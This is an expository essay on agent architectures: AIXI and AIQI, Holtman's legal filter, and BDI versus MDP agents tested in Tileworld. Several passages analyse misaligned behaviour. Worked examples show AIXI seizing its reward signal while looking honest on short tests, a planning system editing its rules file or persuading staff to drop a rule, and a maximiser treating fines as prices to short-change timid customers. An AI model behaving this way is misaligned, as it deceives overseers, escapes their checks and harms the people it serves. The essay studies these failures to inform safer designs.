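The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for going left and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for going right. AIXI therefore goes right, even though it will probably get no reward there.

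AIXI's formula has no separate term for curiosity, but AIXI explores when the information would raise its expected total reward. In a variant of the example, left gives a reward of 1 under both programs, while right gives 0 under the 3-bit program and 3 under the 5-bit one. With one step remaining, AIXI goes left, because right's expected reward is only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With three steps remaining, it tries right first. Right has a 0.8 chance of giving 0, after which AIXI goes left twice for a total of 2, and a 0.2 chance of giving 3, after which AIXI keeps going right for a total of 9. The average is 3.4, compared with 3 for going left every time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about the world.

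A few numbers explain why AIXI went right in the original example. If going right gave a reward of 3 under the 5-bit program, its expected reward would be 0.6, and AIXI would go left. AIXI would also go left if the 5-bit program were 7 bits long, because the two programs' shares would then be 16/17 and 1/17, and the expected reward for going right would be about 0.35. Every choice AIXI makes can be traced to the rewards, the prior (the weights before any evidence) and the length of its life.

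The effect of program length is awkward because the same program has different lengths in different programming languages. Theorists often treat this as irrelevant in the long run, since translating from one universal computer to another adds only a fixed number of bits. Genewein and colleagues think it may matter in practice, and in the example two bits were enough to change the decision.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, weighted by the prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular world. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of machine intelligence. AIXI gets the highest score on this measure by definition, so its score is not independent evidence that intelligence consists of maximising reward.

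AIXI does no goal management. At every step, it recalculates its plan for the rest of its life. If it controlled the delivery robot, it would learn that the customer's offer keeps changing and allow for this before setting off. Commitment saves a real robot computation, which AIXI doesn't need to save. The case for goal management therefore has to rest on the limits of real machines, or on wanting something other than maximum reward.

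### Why nobody can run it

To choose the best action exactly, AIXI would need to know what every program outputs. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as *limit-computable*, which means that some procedure eventually settles on the right answer, though you can never be sure that it has. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that AIXI may be harder to compute than this unless you accept an approximately best action.

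Cruder versions of AIXI do run. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Scaling up is hard. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, estimates that a standard search for a 400-bit solution would take about 2^400 times as long as running the solution, which is impossible in the observable universe. On six simple problems, letting his program reuse pieces of earlier solutions cut the time from 7,150 seconds to 245. Özkural leaves open whether a system as simple to describe as AIXI would be enough in practice, or whether designers also need a cognitive architecture. AIXI's optimality doesn't answer this question, because the proof doesn't account for how much computation AIXI needs.

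You could also make the problem smaller. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that building on expected utility restricts AI to narrow applications, or "small worlds". AIXI avoids this restriction by considering every computable world, but as a result nobody can run it.

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, see a possible route through large language models. They view training a huge model to predict text as a limited version of AIXI's prediction, to which designers could add explicit planning. They acknowledge that AIXI-style theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. How closely today's agents follow this approach is an open question.

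*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent with no model of the world. AIQI directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, it eventually gets as close as you like to the best possible policy. AIXI has no such guarantee, because for any agent that never acts at random, there is some world in which it keeps falling short of the best policy by almost a quarter of the reward scale. But the proof for AIQI makes the demanding assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the correct prediction of future reward. That prediction depends on how AIQI will behave, which in turn depends on its predictions.

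AIQI still has an expected-utility core, but it has no simulated world. Designers who hope to control a core by inspecting or restricting its world model therefore can't assume that the core will have one.

### Taking over the reward signal

In AIXI's formula, a reward is a number that arrives on an input, and nothing ties it to the work the designers meant to reward. Holtman describes a teacher who holds a remote control with one button for approval and another for punishment. A common worry is that the AI might use violence to make the teacher press the approval button forever. Researchers call this *reward tampering*, or *wireheading* if the agent stimulates its own reward signal directly.

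Suppose that honest work earns AIXI a reward of 0.5 per step and it has 1,000 steps left, so working is worth 500. Taking over the reward signal would use up 50 steps without reward and has a 0.7 chance of success, after which AIXI would get 1 per step for the remaining 950. If it fails, the operators switch it off and it gets nothing more. The attempt is worth 0.7 × 950 = 665, so AIXI makes it. With only 60 steps left, working is worth 30 and the attempt is worth 7, so AIXI keeps working, and operators who tested it only on short tasks would see only honest work.

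Hutter thought in 2012 that AIXI probably wouldn't hack its rewards. He compared reward hacking to taking drugs, which leads to an early death and so to little reward in the long run. But the argument only holds if tampering shortens the agent's life, and an agent that also secured its power supply could avoid an early death. *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, a forum post about one of his talks, mentions a theorem that an unconstrained AI would inevitably wirehead.

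One reply is to change what the core scores. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* moves the score inside the sum over programs and replaces the total reward with a utility that depends on the program and the actions. The agent then rates what happens in each candidate world instead of the reward it receives. If the utility counts delivered parcels, faking the reward signal doesn't help, because it delivers no parcels.

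*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) also bases utility on the agent's model of the world, and adds a safeguard for agents that learn their utilities from people. Such an agent could raise its score by changing those people, so Hibbard has it judge outcomes by the values people hold at a different time from the outcomes.

These proposals remove the reason to fake the signal, but they leave the hard problem of writing a function that can find the parcels in any program. The program that best predicts the robot's camera images might model the world as particles, or as something nobody has thought of, so the designers can't know in advance which part of it corresponds to a parcel.

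### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. Every program q takes AIXI's actions as an input from outside. AIXI therefore can't represent an engineer who opens its casing and changes how it chooses actions. At most, it could learn that in some worlds its actions stop having any effect.

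This makes AIXI a poor illustration of Omohundro's drive to protect one's goals from change. Each max in the formula assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the same way, whatever anyone does to it. AIXI might still avoid the engineer if it had learned that its buttons stop working afterwards.

The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version in a world that simply repeats the agent's last action back to it, and found that for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Those sequences are deliberately chosen to make learning hard, though, and the agent might never produce them itself. A standard adjustment to the agent's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic world, but nobody knows whether anything similar works for worlds that involve chance.

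Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. With the oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include the agent itself. This version is limit-computable, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they don't know how it would handle improving itself.

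*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that interact with one another. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and it predicts its own actions together with those of the other agents. This affects what the agent does as well as what it can represent.

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent of the older kind treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. An embedded agent treats its choice as evidence about the copy's. If it assigns probability s to both making the same choice,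 cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s. It cooperates if s is above 5/7 (about 0.71).

Both agents maximise expected utility with the same payoffs, but they make opposite choices. The instruction "build an expected-utility core" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which probabilities to use.

Genewein and colleagues credit this work with addressing the problem that AIXI cannot consider itself or other AIXI agents as part of the world. But self-prediction does not protect the reward signal from tampering, and an agent that understands its own hardware might find tampering easier.

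### The argument from guarantees

AIXI has many gaps, but it is completely formal, so safety researchers can study its behaviour before anyone builds anything like it. Hutter thinks this could eventually give definite answers to questions such as whether a reward maximiser would threaten its teacher.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also had an engineering argument. In a conversation published by MIRI (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, compared safe AI with autopilot software. Engineers who write such software want guarantees about its behaviour, so they choose a very different architecture from the one that would take the least effort. He thought the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that a system designed for safety from the start would look nothing like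 it.

Yudkowsky wanted rigour in the parts of an AI that set policy or rewrite the system, where one mistake could permanently change what the system is for. If a safe AI needed a proof, he didn't mind how a subsystem found it, as long as the subsystem couldn't break out and do damage. He was also fairly relaxed about a learned vision system, because it forms beliefs and doesn't choose policies. He thought you could use pieces of a kluge in a safe design, but probably couldn't add a safe design to a finished kluge.

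Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei disagreed. Steinhardt thought that the more technical research was done into safety, the later developers could add safety to a system. He also pointed out that the brain has no small decision-making core and keeps working if you cut part of it out. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because nobody fully understood its perception, and asked at what level of the system the overall goals begin to matter. Yudkowsky answered that 10,000 successful trials in simulation are weak evidence about the real world, because the real world isn't another draw from the same distribution. He added that a system risks a critical failure every time it modifies itself.

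AI companies have since taken the quick route, roughly as Muehlhauser expected. He and the critics disagreed about whether anyone could make the resulting systems safe afterwards, and that question is still open.

The argument also supports an expected-utility core less than it may seem to, because a guarantee's value depends on what is guaranteed. Theorists have proved that AIXI gets the most expected reward, by tampering if necessary. Autopilot engineers want limits on behaviour, and a maximiser has no such limits unless something outside it imposes them.

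### Holtman's legal filter

Holtman keeps the maximiser and adds a limit. His model is a company with compliance officers, who can block a plan however profitable it would be. His system chooses in four steps:

1. It lists the actions it could take.
2. It removes the illegal ones.
3. It estimates the profit from each of the rest.
4. It carries out the most profitable.

The compliance software takes a description of the action and its context, such as the age of the person who would see an ad, and answers yes or no. Holtman suggests using an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that applies rules written by hand. The company's lawyers identify the relevant laws, and programmers turn them into rules. He says companies routinely deploy architectures like this one, but that machine-learning researchers find expert systems unfashionable and would rather propose research on converting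 the law automatically.

This design gives a guarantee of the kind that MIRI wanted, though a narrow one. The system never performs an action that its rules mark as illegal, even if its profit estimates are completely wrong. An engineer can check this without understanding how the system estimates profit. But the rules may not match the law, so the system could still do something illegal.

### A filter compared with a penalty

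The obvious alternative to a legal filter is to include the law in the quantity the agent maximises. Naudé gives the general form, in which the agent maximises the expected value of its utility minus the costs its action imposes on others.

Suppose a website can show one of three ads and expects them to earn 5, 4 and 3 cents. The 5-cent ad is for gambling and the viewer is a minor, so showing it is illegal. With a filter, the system removes the gambling ad and shows the 4-cent ad. With a penalty of 0.5 cents for illegality instead, the gambling ad scores 4.5 and the system still shows it. Any penalty above 1 cent would work here, but if the gambling ad earned 50 cents, the penalty would have to be above 46 cents.

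The expected penalty from a fine is often small. If a regulator charges 100 cents for an illegal ad but catches only one in 200, the expected fine is 0.5 cents per ad. Hibbard imagines a chief executive who tells a very capable AI to maximise profits. The AI may avoid harmful acts because of their legal consequences, but it will commit them if it can find a way round those consequences.

Holtman is also concerned about who would suffer from this. Suppose a company owes two customers $10 each, and is fined $40 if it withholds the money and the customer complains. A persistent customer complains with probability 0.5, so the expected fine is $20 and the AI pays. A timid customer complains with probability 0.1, so the expected fine is $4 and the AI keeps the money.

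Holtman considers having the AI count every fine at 100 times its real size. The expected fine for the timid customer rises from $4 to $400, so the AI pays the refund. But if a customer has a one in 1,000 chance of complaining, the expected cost is still only $4, and the AI withholds the refund. He therefore thinks it would be safer to penalise the mistreatment itself. A penalty of $12 for each refund wrongly withheld would get everyone their money, whether or not they complain.

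He also proposes giving the AI a deliberately incorrect model of the world, one without a regulator. The AI then can't treat a fine as a price, or sort customers by how likely they are to complain. In the refund example, however, removing the regulator also means that withholding refunds costs the AI nothing, so it would keep every customer's $10, whether or not they were likely to complain. The designers would still need a filter or a direct penalty.

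Editing the model is also difficult, because deep learning can spread a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that the floor is made of wood, across a huge set of numbers. When Holtman wrote, nobody had a reliable way to edit those numbers so that the model would represent the floor as lava. He instead leaves the learned model unchanged and wraps it in a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, which produces the desired wrong predictions.

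### Which part is in control

The test for a controlling part applies directly to the three ads. Each row of the table makes one change to the original set-up.

| What the experimenter changes | No legal limit | Filter | Penalty of 0.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows the gambling ad | Shows the 4-cent ad | Shows the gambling ad |
| Raises the gambling ad's earnings to 50 cents | Shows the gambling ad | Shows the 4-cent ad | Shows the gambling ad |
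| Lowers the 4-cent ad's earnings to 2 cents | Shows the gambling ad | Shows the 3-cent ad | Shows the gambling ad |
| Makes the gambling ad legal | Shows the gambling ad | Shows the gambling ad | Shows the gambling ad |
| Makes the 4-cent ad illegal as well | Shows the gambling ad | Shows the 3-cent ad | Shows the gambling ad |

The filtered system removes the ads that break the rules and then chooses the most profitable of the rest, so it never picks the gambling ad, however profitable that ad is. With a penalty instead, the system weighs profit and law on the same scale, so whether it picks the gambling ad depends on how large the profit is relative to the penalty.

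You could describe the filtered system as an as-if maximiser that gives illegal ads a utility of minus infinity, but this description fails when the law is uncertain. A real maximiser with this utility would avoid an ad that had a one in a million chance of being illegal, if it had any alternative, just as Bales's agent accepts no risk of a dreaded outcome. But the filter only passes or blocks each ad, and any remaining doubt about an ad it has passed has no effect on what the system chooses.

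### When the filter gets a case wrong

If the filter wrongly removes the 4-cent ad, the website shows the 3-cent ad and earns a cent less. Letting an illegal ad through is more serious, because the maximiser picks the most profitable ad that passes the filter, and that may well be the illegal one.

A filter that is good enough for a system that chooses at random can be much too weak for a maximiser. Suppose that the list contains 900 legal ads and 100 illegal ones, that every illegal ad would earn more than any legal ad, and that the filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each illegal ad. The chance that at least one illegal ad gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in which case the maximiser shows an illegal ad. A system that chose at random from the ads that got through would show an illegal one only about 0.1% of the time.

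A penalty that relied on the same software would miss the same ads, but it would handle doubtful cases better because it could grow with the probability that an ad is illegal. It would also handle conflicting rules better. If every option breaks some rule, the filter removes them all and the designers need a default. Showing no ad is a fine default for a website, but doing nothing is a bad one for a car on a motorway. Hibbard argues for utility functions partly because they can express the preferences behind a set of rules and settle conflicts between them.

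The ad system chooses one ad at a time, so it has nothing to gain from weakening its filter, but a system that plans ahead can gain from doing so. If removing the gambling rule would raise its earnings from 4 to 5 cents on each of the next 1,000 views, editing the rules file would earn it an extra 1,000 cents. The system will edit the file if that action is on its list and no rule forbids it. The designers can add a rule against editing the file, but they would also have to think of the other ways to get the gambling rule removed, such as persuading an employee to do it.

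## Tileworld: the two designs tested on the same task

AIXI can score every option because it has unlimited computing power, and Holtman's ad system can because it has only three ads. Most agents have more options than they can score, and the world keeps changing while they think. In the 1980s, researchers designed agents for this situation, and from 1990 they tested them on Tileworld, a simulated grid. In 2004, two researchers used Tileworld to compare an agent of this kind with agents that had an expected-utility core.

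### Commitment as a way to save thinking

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people need intentions as well as desires. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises his view, a desire is for a state someone might prefer, while an intention is a commitment to a course of action that limits what they deliberate about afterwards. You may want both a beach holiday and a hiking holiday, but once you choose the beach, you stop comparing mountain huts and start looking up trains to the coast.

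Bratman then worked with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack on a machine that could do the same. Their 1988 design included a filter, which Pollack describes in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The agent commits to its existing goals and screens out new options that conflict with them, unless an option looks important enough to override the filter. While carrying a parcel, the delivery robot might ignore any new job worth less than 50 and stop to think about those worth more. The filter has to take little computation, so it would check only the new job's value and wouldn't work out a route.

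The filter will sometimes screen out a job the robot should have taken. Pollack accepts this because deliberation takes time, during which options appear, disappear and change in value. An agent that always finishes its calculation may therefore find the best response to a situation that no longer exists.

### How a BDI agent works

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent puts this idea into a program. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, give its control loop, which runs roughly as follows:

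1. The agent observes the world and updates its beliefs.
2. It decides whether to reconsider its intention. If it decides not to, it goes straight to step 5.
3. It lists its options (its desires) and deliberates over them. The option it picks becomes its intention.
4. If its current plan doesn't serve that intention, it makes a new plan.
5. It carries out the next action in the plan and returns to step 1.

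The rule in step 2 sets how committed the agent is. A *cautious* agent reconsiders before every action, and a *bold* agent reconsiders only when it has finished its plan. Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its intention. It can't be sure when that is without deliberating, so in practice it needs a way to guess that takes little computation.

### How an MDP agent works

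The expected-utility agent in these experiments does its thinking in advance. Its designers describe the task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which Simari and Parsons (2004), in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, define by five things:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the expected immediate reward R(s, a);
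- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A solution to an MDP is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. One way to find the best policy is *value iteration*. The agent starts by giving every state a value of 0, and then updates all the values again and again with this formula:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + β × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)]

A state's value is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. Once the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one that maximizes this sum.

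Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C. A hole worth 6 points is just beyond A, and a hole worth 10 is just beyond C. The agent moves one square at a time, the run ends when it reaches a hole, and β is 0.9.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Round 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In round 1, the agent accounts only for the holes next to A and C. In round 2, it calculates that B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and in round 3 that going right from A is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, more than the 6 points for going left. A fourth round changes nothing. The best policy is therefore to go right from every square, while an agent that headed for the nearest hole would go left from A.

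Once it has the policy, the agent looks up its current state and acts. It holds no intentions that it might need to reconsider, and because the policy covers every state, it always has an action to take when something goes wrong.

### A grid with disappearing holes

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot and an unpredictable environment, both of which had many adjustable settings. The robot moved around a grid, avoided obstacles, and scored points by pushing tiles into holes that appeared and disappeared at random.

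Most of the later experiments used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by stepping onto a hole. It can see the whole grid at no cost, and it always finds a correct route, but it plans for only one hole at a time. Researchers measured its *effectiveness*, which is roughly its score as a share of the score it could have got. They varied two main settings:

- *Dynamism* is the number of steps the world takes for each step by the agent.
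- *Planning cost* is the number of steps for which the agent stands still each time it makes a plan.

Planning time delays a cautious agent much more than a bold one. If a hole is 8 moves away and planning takes 4 steps, a bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 8 = 12 steps. A cautious agent plans before every move, so it needs 8 × (4 + 1) = 40 steps, and the hole may well have disappeared by then.

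### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents with cautious ones on the simplified grid. According to Simari and Parsons, performance in these experiments depended on how fast the world changed, how often the agent reconsidered, how much it knew, and how reliably its actions worked.

Schut and Wooldridge ran the comparison again on a 20×20 grid. Each hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. They varied dynamism from 1 to 80 and planning cost from 0 to 4, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps each.

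When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. At that speed, a hole lasts only about 9 to 34 moves, so a bold agent often walks towards a hole that has gone, or past a new one that is closer. When making a plan took 4 steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, as expected from the arithmetic above.

The bold agent's early lead is odd, because replanning doesn't delay a cautious agent when planning takes no time. Schut and Wooldridge say the lead fits the intuition that sticking to a plan helps when little is likely to change, but they don't identify what the cautious agent did wrong.

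They also built an *adaptive* agent, which decides for itself when to reconsider. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If the hole it is heading for is closer than the result, it carries on. For example, if the average distance is 10 and it expects 4 new holes, the result is 2.5, so it carries on if its hole is 2 steps away and reconsiders if its hole is 6 steps away.

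This agent beat the other two at every speed when planning took no time. When planning took 4 steps, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It had the advantage of knowing in advance how often holes appear, which a robot in a new building wouldn't know.

The adaptive agent, the most successful BDI agent in these experiments, used a rough expected-utility calculation to decide when to reconsider its intentions. The rule comes from a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action that an agent can score. The adaptive agent compares the estimated value of deliberating again with the value of its next move, and does whichever is better.

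The reconsideration rule still passes the test for a controlling part. The bold and cautious agents had the same beliefs, chose holes in the same way and got the same reward for reaching one. They differed only in the reconsideration rule, and that difference changed which holes they pursued.

Pollack repeated the comparison on a harder version of Tileworld. Her agent had to manage its fuel and build stockpiles, and it scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds and ran 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination.

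The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every speed. The advantage was modest, but statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest settings. It grew as the world sped up, and then shrank. In a slow world, an agent has plenty of time to think, so it gains little by thinking less. At higher speeds, it gains more by ignoring distractions, but it can complete only a few of the tasks on offer, so it loses more each time it ignores a good opportunity.

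Pollack's least committed agent never overtook the most committed one, unlike the cautious agent in Schut and Wooldridge's experiment. This may be because deliberation always took time in her version and her most committed agent occasionally reconsidered.

### Too many states to count

These experiments compared BDI agents only with one another, so nobody knew how far any of them fell short of the best possible performance. Simari and Parsons set out to measure this gap with an MDP agent.

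A state of the simplified Tileworld consists of the agent's position and the arrangement of holes. On an n×n grid, there are n² positions, and each of the n² squares either has a hole or doesn't. That makes n² × 2^(n²) states, and value iteration has to update all of them in every round. This calculation is finite, whereas AIXI's is impossible in principle, but Simari and Parsons put the practical limit at a 4×4 or 5×5 grid.

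They therefore made the problem smaller in two ways. Some of their agents tracked only the closest one, two or three holes. The table gives the number of states under each description.

| Grid | All holes | Three closest holes | Closest hole only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4,608 | 1,161 | 81 |
| 4×4 | 1,048,576 | 11,136 | 256 |
| 7×7 | about 10^16 | 962,801 | 2,401 |
| 20×20 | about 10^123 | about 4.3 billion | 160,000 |

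Tracking only the closest hole takes little computation, but the agent can't tell which of two equally close holes is the better choice when one is beside a cluster of others. Simari and Parsons tried to fix this by adding a measure of how many other holes were near each one. To their surprise, this seemed to make the agents perform worse.

Their other method was a *moving window*. They solved the full problem for a 4×4 grid, then overlapped four copies to make a 7×7 window with the agent in the centre. Each copy gives a move and its expected utility, and the agent makes the move with the highest value. The agent never considers holes in different copies together, so it can't plan a route that combines them.

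Simari and Parsons ran each agent 20 times at every level of dynamism, and plotted the results as curves without a table of scores:

- On the 7×7 grid, the MDP agent that tracked three holes appeared to be the best of the approximations. It reached a larger share of the holes than the BDI agent did, even when the BDI agent could plan for free.
- On the 20×20 grid, the BDI agent was far ahead in slow worlds and was never behind. The gap closed at extreme speeds, where most holes disappeared before any agent could reach them.

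On the large grid, the BDI agent won even though its planning cost of 2 meant it had to stand still while it planned. The two MDP agents it beat, the window agent and the three-hole agent, did about equally well.

This fits what we would expect from each design when computation is limited. The MDP agent used a simplified model and carried out whichever option ranked highest. The BDI agent used a cruder method to choose, but could apply it to the whole grid.

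The large-grid experiment compared how far the agents could see as well as how they chose, which makes its result less general. The BDI agent could see all 400 squares, while the MDP agent's moving window covered 49. An MDP agent that tracked only the closest hole on the whole 20×20 grid would have needed 160,000 states, far fewer than the full 4×4 problem, which Simari and Parsons could solve. It would probably have behaved much like a BDI agent that heads for the closest hole. The MDP agent that failed on the large grid solved a small part of the problem almost exactly, and there are other ways to approximate expected utility.

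In a short companion paper, *Rational Decision Making in Autonomous Agents*, Simari and Parsons expect BDI agents to do better in general, because most environments are so complex that an MDP agent must rely on simplifications. Their evidence for this is weak, since it comes from two grid sizes and a few approximations that they call somewhat crude. Their later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model* (2011), makes the more careful claim that the MDP agent does consistently better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large to solve exactly.

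The Tileworld experiments also covered only part of the wider dispute. Every agent had the same permanent goal of reaching holes, and nobody tried to change it. The experiments therefore provide evidence about when an agent should drop a plan and how it copes with limited computation, but not about whether its final goals would drift or it would resist correction.

### When a committed agent is optimal

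Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, asked how different the two designs are. The paper treats an intention as a state the agent has committed to bringing about, and a plan as a fixed sequence of actions for reaching that state. A plan *obeys* a policy if, in every state the agent expects to pass through, the plan and the policy give the same action.

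They proved that a BDI agent's plans obey the optimal policy if its choice of goal and its choice of plan both maximise expected utility. This holds even if actions can fail. It also holds if the agent can't see everything, provided that each state is replaced by a set of probabilities for where the agent might be. The proofs are short because an agent that picks the best goal and the best way to reach it already follows the optimal policy.

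The condition is hard to meet. Suppose β is 0.9 and an agent can choose between a hole worth 10 points, nine steps away, and a hole worth 6 points, two steps away. The first has a discounted value of 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.3 and the second 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, so the agent should go to the second hole. But if a shortcut put the first hole three steps away, its discounted value would be 8.1, and the agent should go there instead.

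In the BDI loop, the agent chooses its goal in step 3 and plans a route in step 4, so when it chooses, it doesn't yet know how far it will have to walk or how likely it is to get there. To be sure of choosing correctly, it would first have to plan a route to every hole, which is the work that commitment was supposed to save. Simari and Parsons give this as the reason BDI agents struggle to behave optimally. In their proof for worlds without chance, the agent picks the goal with the highest reward, which works only if the reward already takes the journey into account.

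A plan that follows the optimal policy can do worse than the policy. In one example, an agent starts in state 18 and plans three actions that should take it to state 79. The second action goes wrong and leaves it in state 28. If it carries on with the third action, it ends up back in state 18. The policy includes a suitable action for state 28, but the plan doesn't cover that state, so the agent needs to notice the problem and reconsider in time.

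Simari and Parsons also do the reverse, turning a plan into a policy. They give the states along the plan's path rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3, then use value iteration to fill in values for the rest of the world. The agent can start acting before the calculation is complete. If it strays from the path early on, it takes the shortest way back, even if there is a better route to the goal from where it is.

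Converting everything a BDI agent might do into one policy would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly, so this mapping is mainly of theoretical interest. Simari and Parsons thought combining the two designs was more promising. A robot in a large building could plan which rooms to go through, then solve a small MDP inside each one. Committing to the plan would divide the problem into pieces small enough for an expected-utility calculation, but they had not yet tested this.

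### Bigger worlds and mixed designs

Simari and Parsons stored a separate value for every state. A neural network can instead estimate the value of a state it has never encountered from that state's similarity to those it has. Google DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, combined such estimates with search and mastered the board game Go, which has about 10^170 legal positions, far more than the 10^123 states of the 20×20 Tileworld. A large number of states therefore no longer rules out an expected-utility core, although a learned estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate.

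Researchers have also combined the two designs since the beginning. In 1991, *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, by Rao and Georgeff, showed how an agent could deliberate using a tree of probabilities and payoffs, then form an intention from the result.

*Hybrid POMDP-BDI* (Rens and Meyer, 2015) gives each goal a level of desire that changes over time, and combines this with an MDP-style planner for agents that can't see everything. In experiments, the agent could pursue its goals while also collecting unrelated rewards. A later version, *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016), usually performs only a few actions before it looks for a new plan, so its plans have little time to go out of date. If the world changes faster than that, the agent needs a separate system for quick reactions.

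Archibald, Calder and colleagues described the behaviour of a BDI programming language as an MDP to work out how likely an agent is to complete its mission and which choices of intention and plan would make success most likely. The designer of a BDI agent could then use expected utility to check the program before running it.

More recent hybrids add machine learning. In *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a BDI layer assigns search-and-rescue tasks to drones and chooses between plans using both explicit rules and neural networks. Like Pollack's filter, the layer limits the number of desires under consideration, and it interrupts a commitment under fixed conditions, replanning when progress stalls or a new task arrives.

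Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, surveyed 98 papers on agents that combine learning with a BDI or similar structure. In 81 of them, the learned part represents the agent's beliefs, makes its plans, or does both. Very few use learning to generate desires or resolve conflicts between beliefs. The survey suggests this is because those steps ideally need formal checks, and a neural network's behavior is hard to verify. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) finds that current hybrids also lack a way of handling reconsideration that transfers between domains.

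### Whether commitment still pays when thinking is cheap

The original case for commitment was that thinking takes a lot of computation. This argument weakens as computing gets cheaper. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) works out mathematically what would remain of the case for commitment.

In Tewari's model, when part of an agent's plan stops working, the agent can repair the plan, make a new one or give up on the goal. Suppose the best new plan is worth 100, minus 5 for the effort of finding it, and the repaired plan is worth 94, minus 2 for the effort of repairing it. Replanning yields 95 and repairing yields 92, so the agent should replan.

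Now suppose other people have organised their work around the old plan, so each action the agent changes reduces the total value by 1. Repairing the plan changes one action and now yields 91, while replanning changes seven and yields 88, so the agent should repair the old plan. If some other use of its time were worth more than 91, it should give up on the goal.

Tewari proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an agent should repair its plan when the damage is below a certain threshold and replan or give up when it is above. A plan's structure affects how quickly it reaches this threshold. In a chain of ten actions that each depend on the one before, a failure at a random point means rechecking 5.5 actions on average, compared with 3 in a plan made of two separate chains of five.

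If replanning takes no time or computation, the only reason to keep a plan in this model is that others depend on it. Commitment would then have a much smaller role, mostly in teams and in systems whose plans a person has approved. But the model assumes that a new plan is always the best one available, and experiments with language models cast doubt on this.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a language model play Crafter, a grid game inspired by Minecraft. They told it to write a new plan every step, every two steps, every four steps, and so on, or never to plan. It did best at intermediate frequencies. They found the same pattern in a task where the model explored a network of connected points. In that task, the version that planned at every step doubled back the most.

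Both environments wait for the model to finish planning, so lost time can't explain the result. Paglieri and colleagues think each new plan may differ from the last for no good reason, so the agent keeps changing direction. They also suggest that long records of past plans may distract the model from what matters. Either way, sticking to a plan can help an agent even when replanning loses no time and nobody else is relying on the plan.

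Telling a model to plan "only when necessary" didn't work reliably, so the researchers trained a smaller one to decide when to plan. They first gave it examples of games in which another model planned every few steps. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, with an optional penalty for longer plans. Without the first stage, the model that could plan did worse than one that couldn't. The trained model slightly outscored a model almost nine times its size without this training (0.387 against 0.379), while writing 85% less text.

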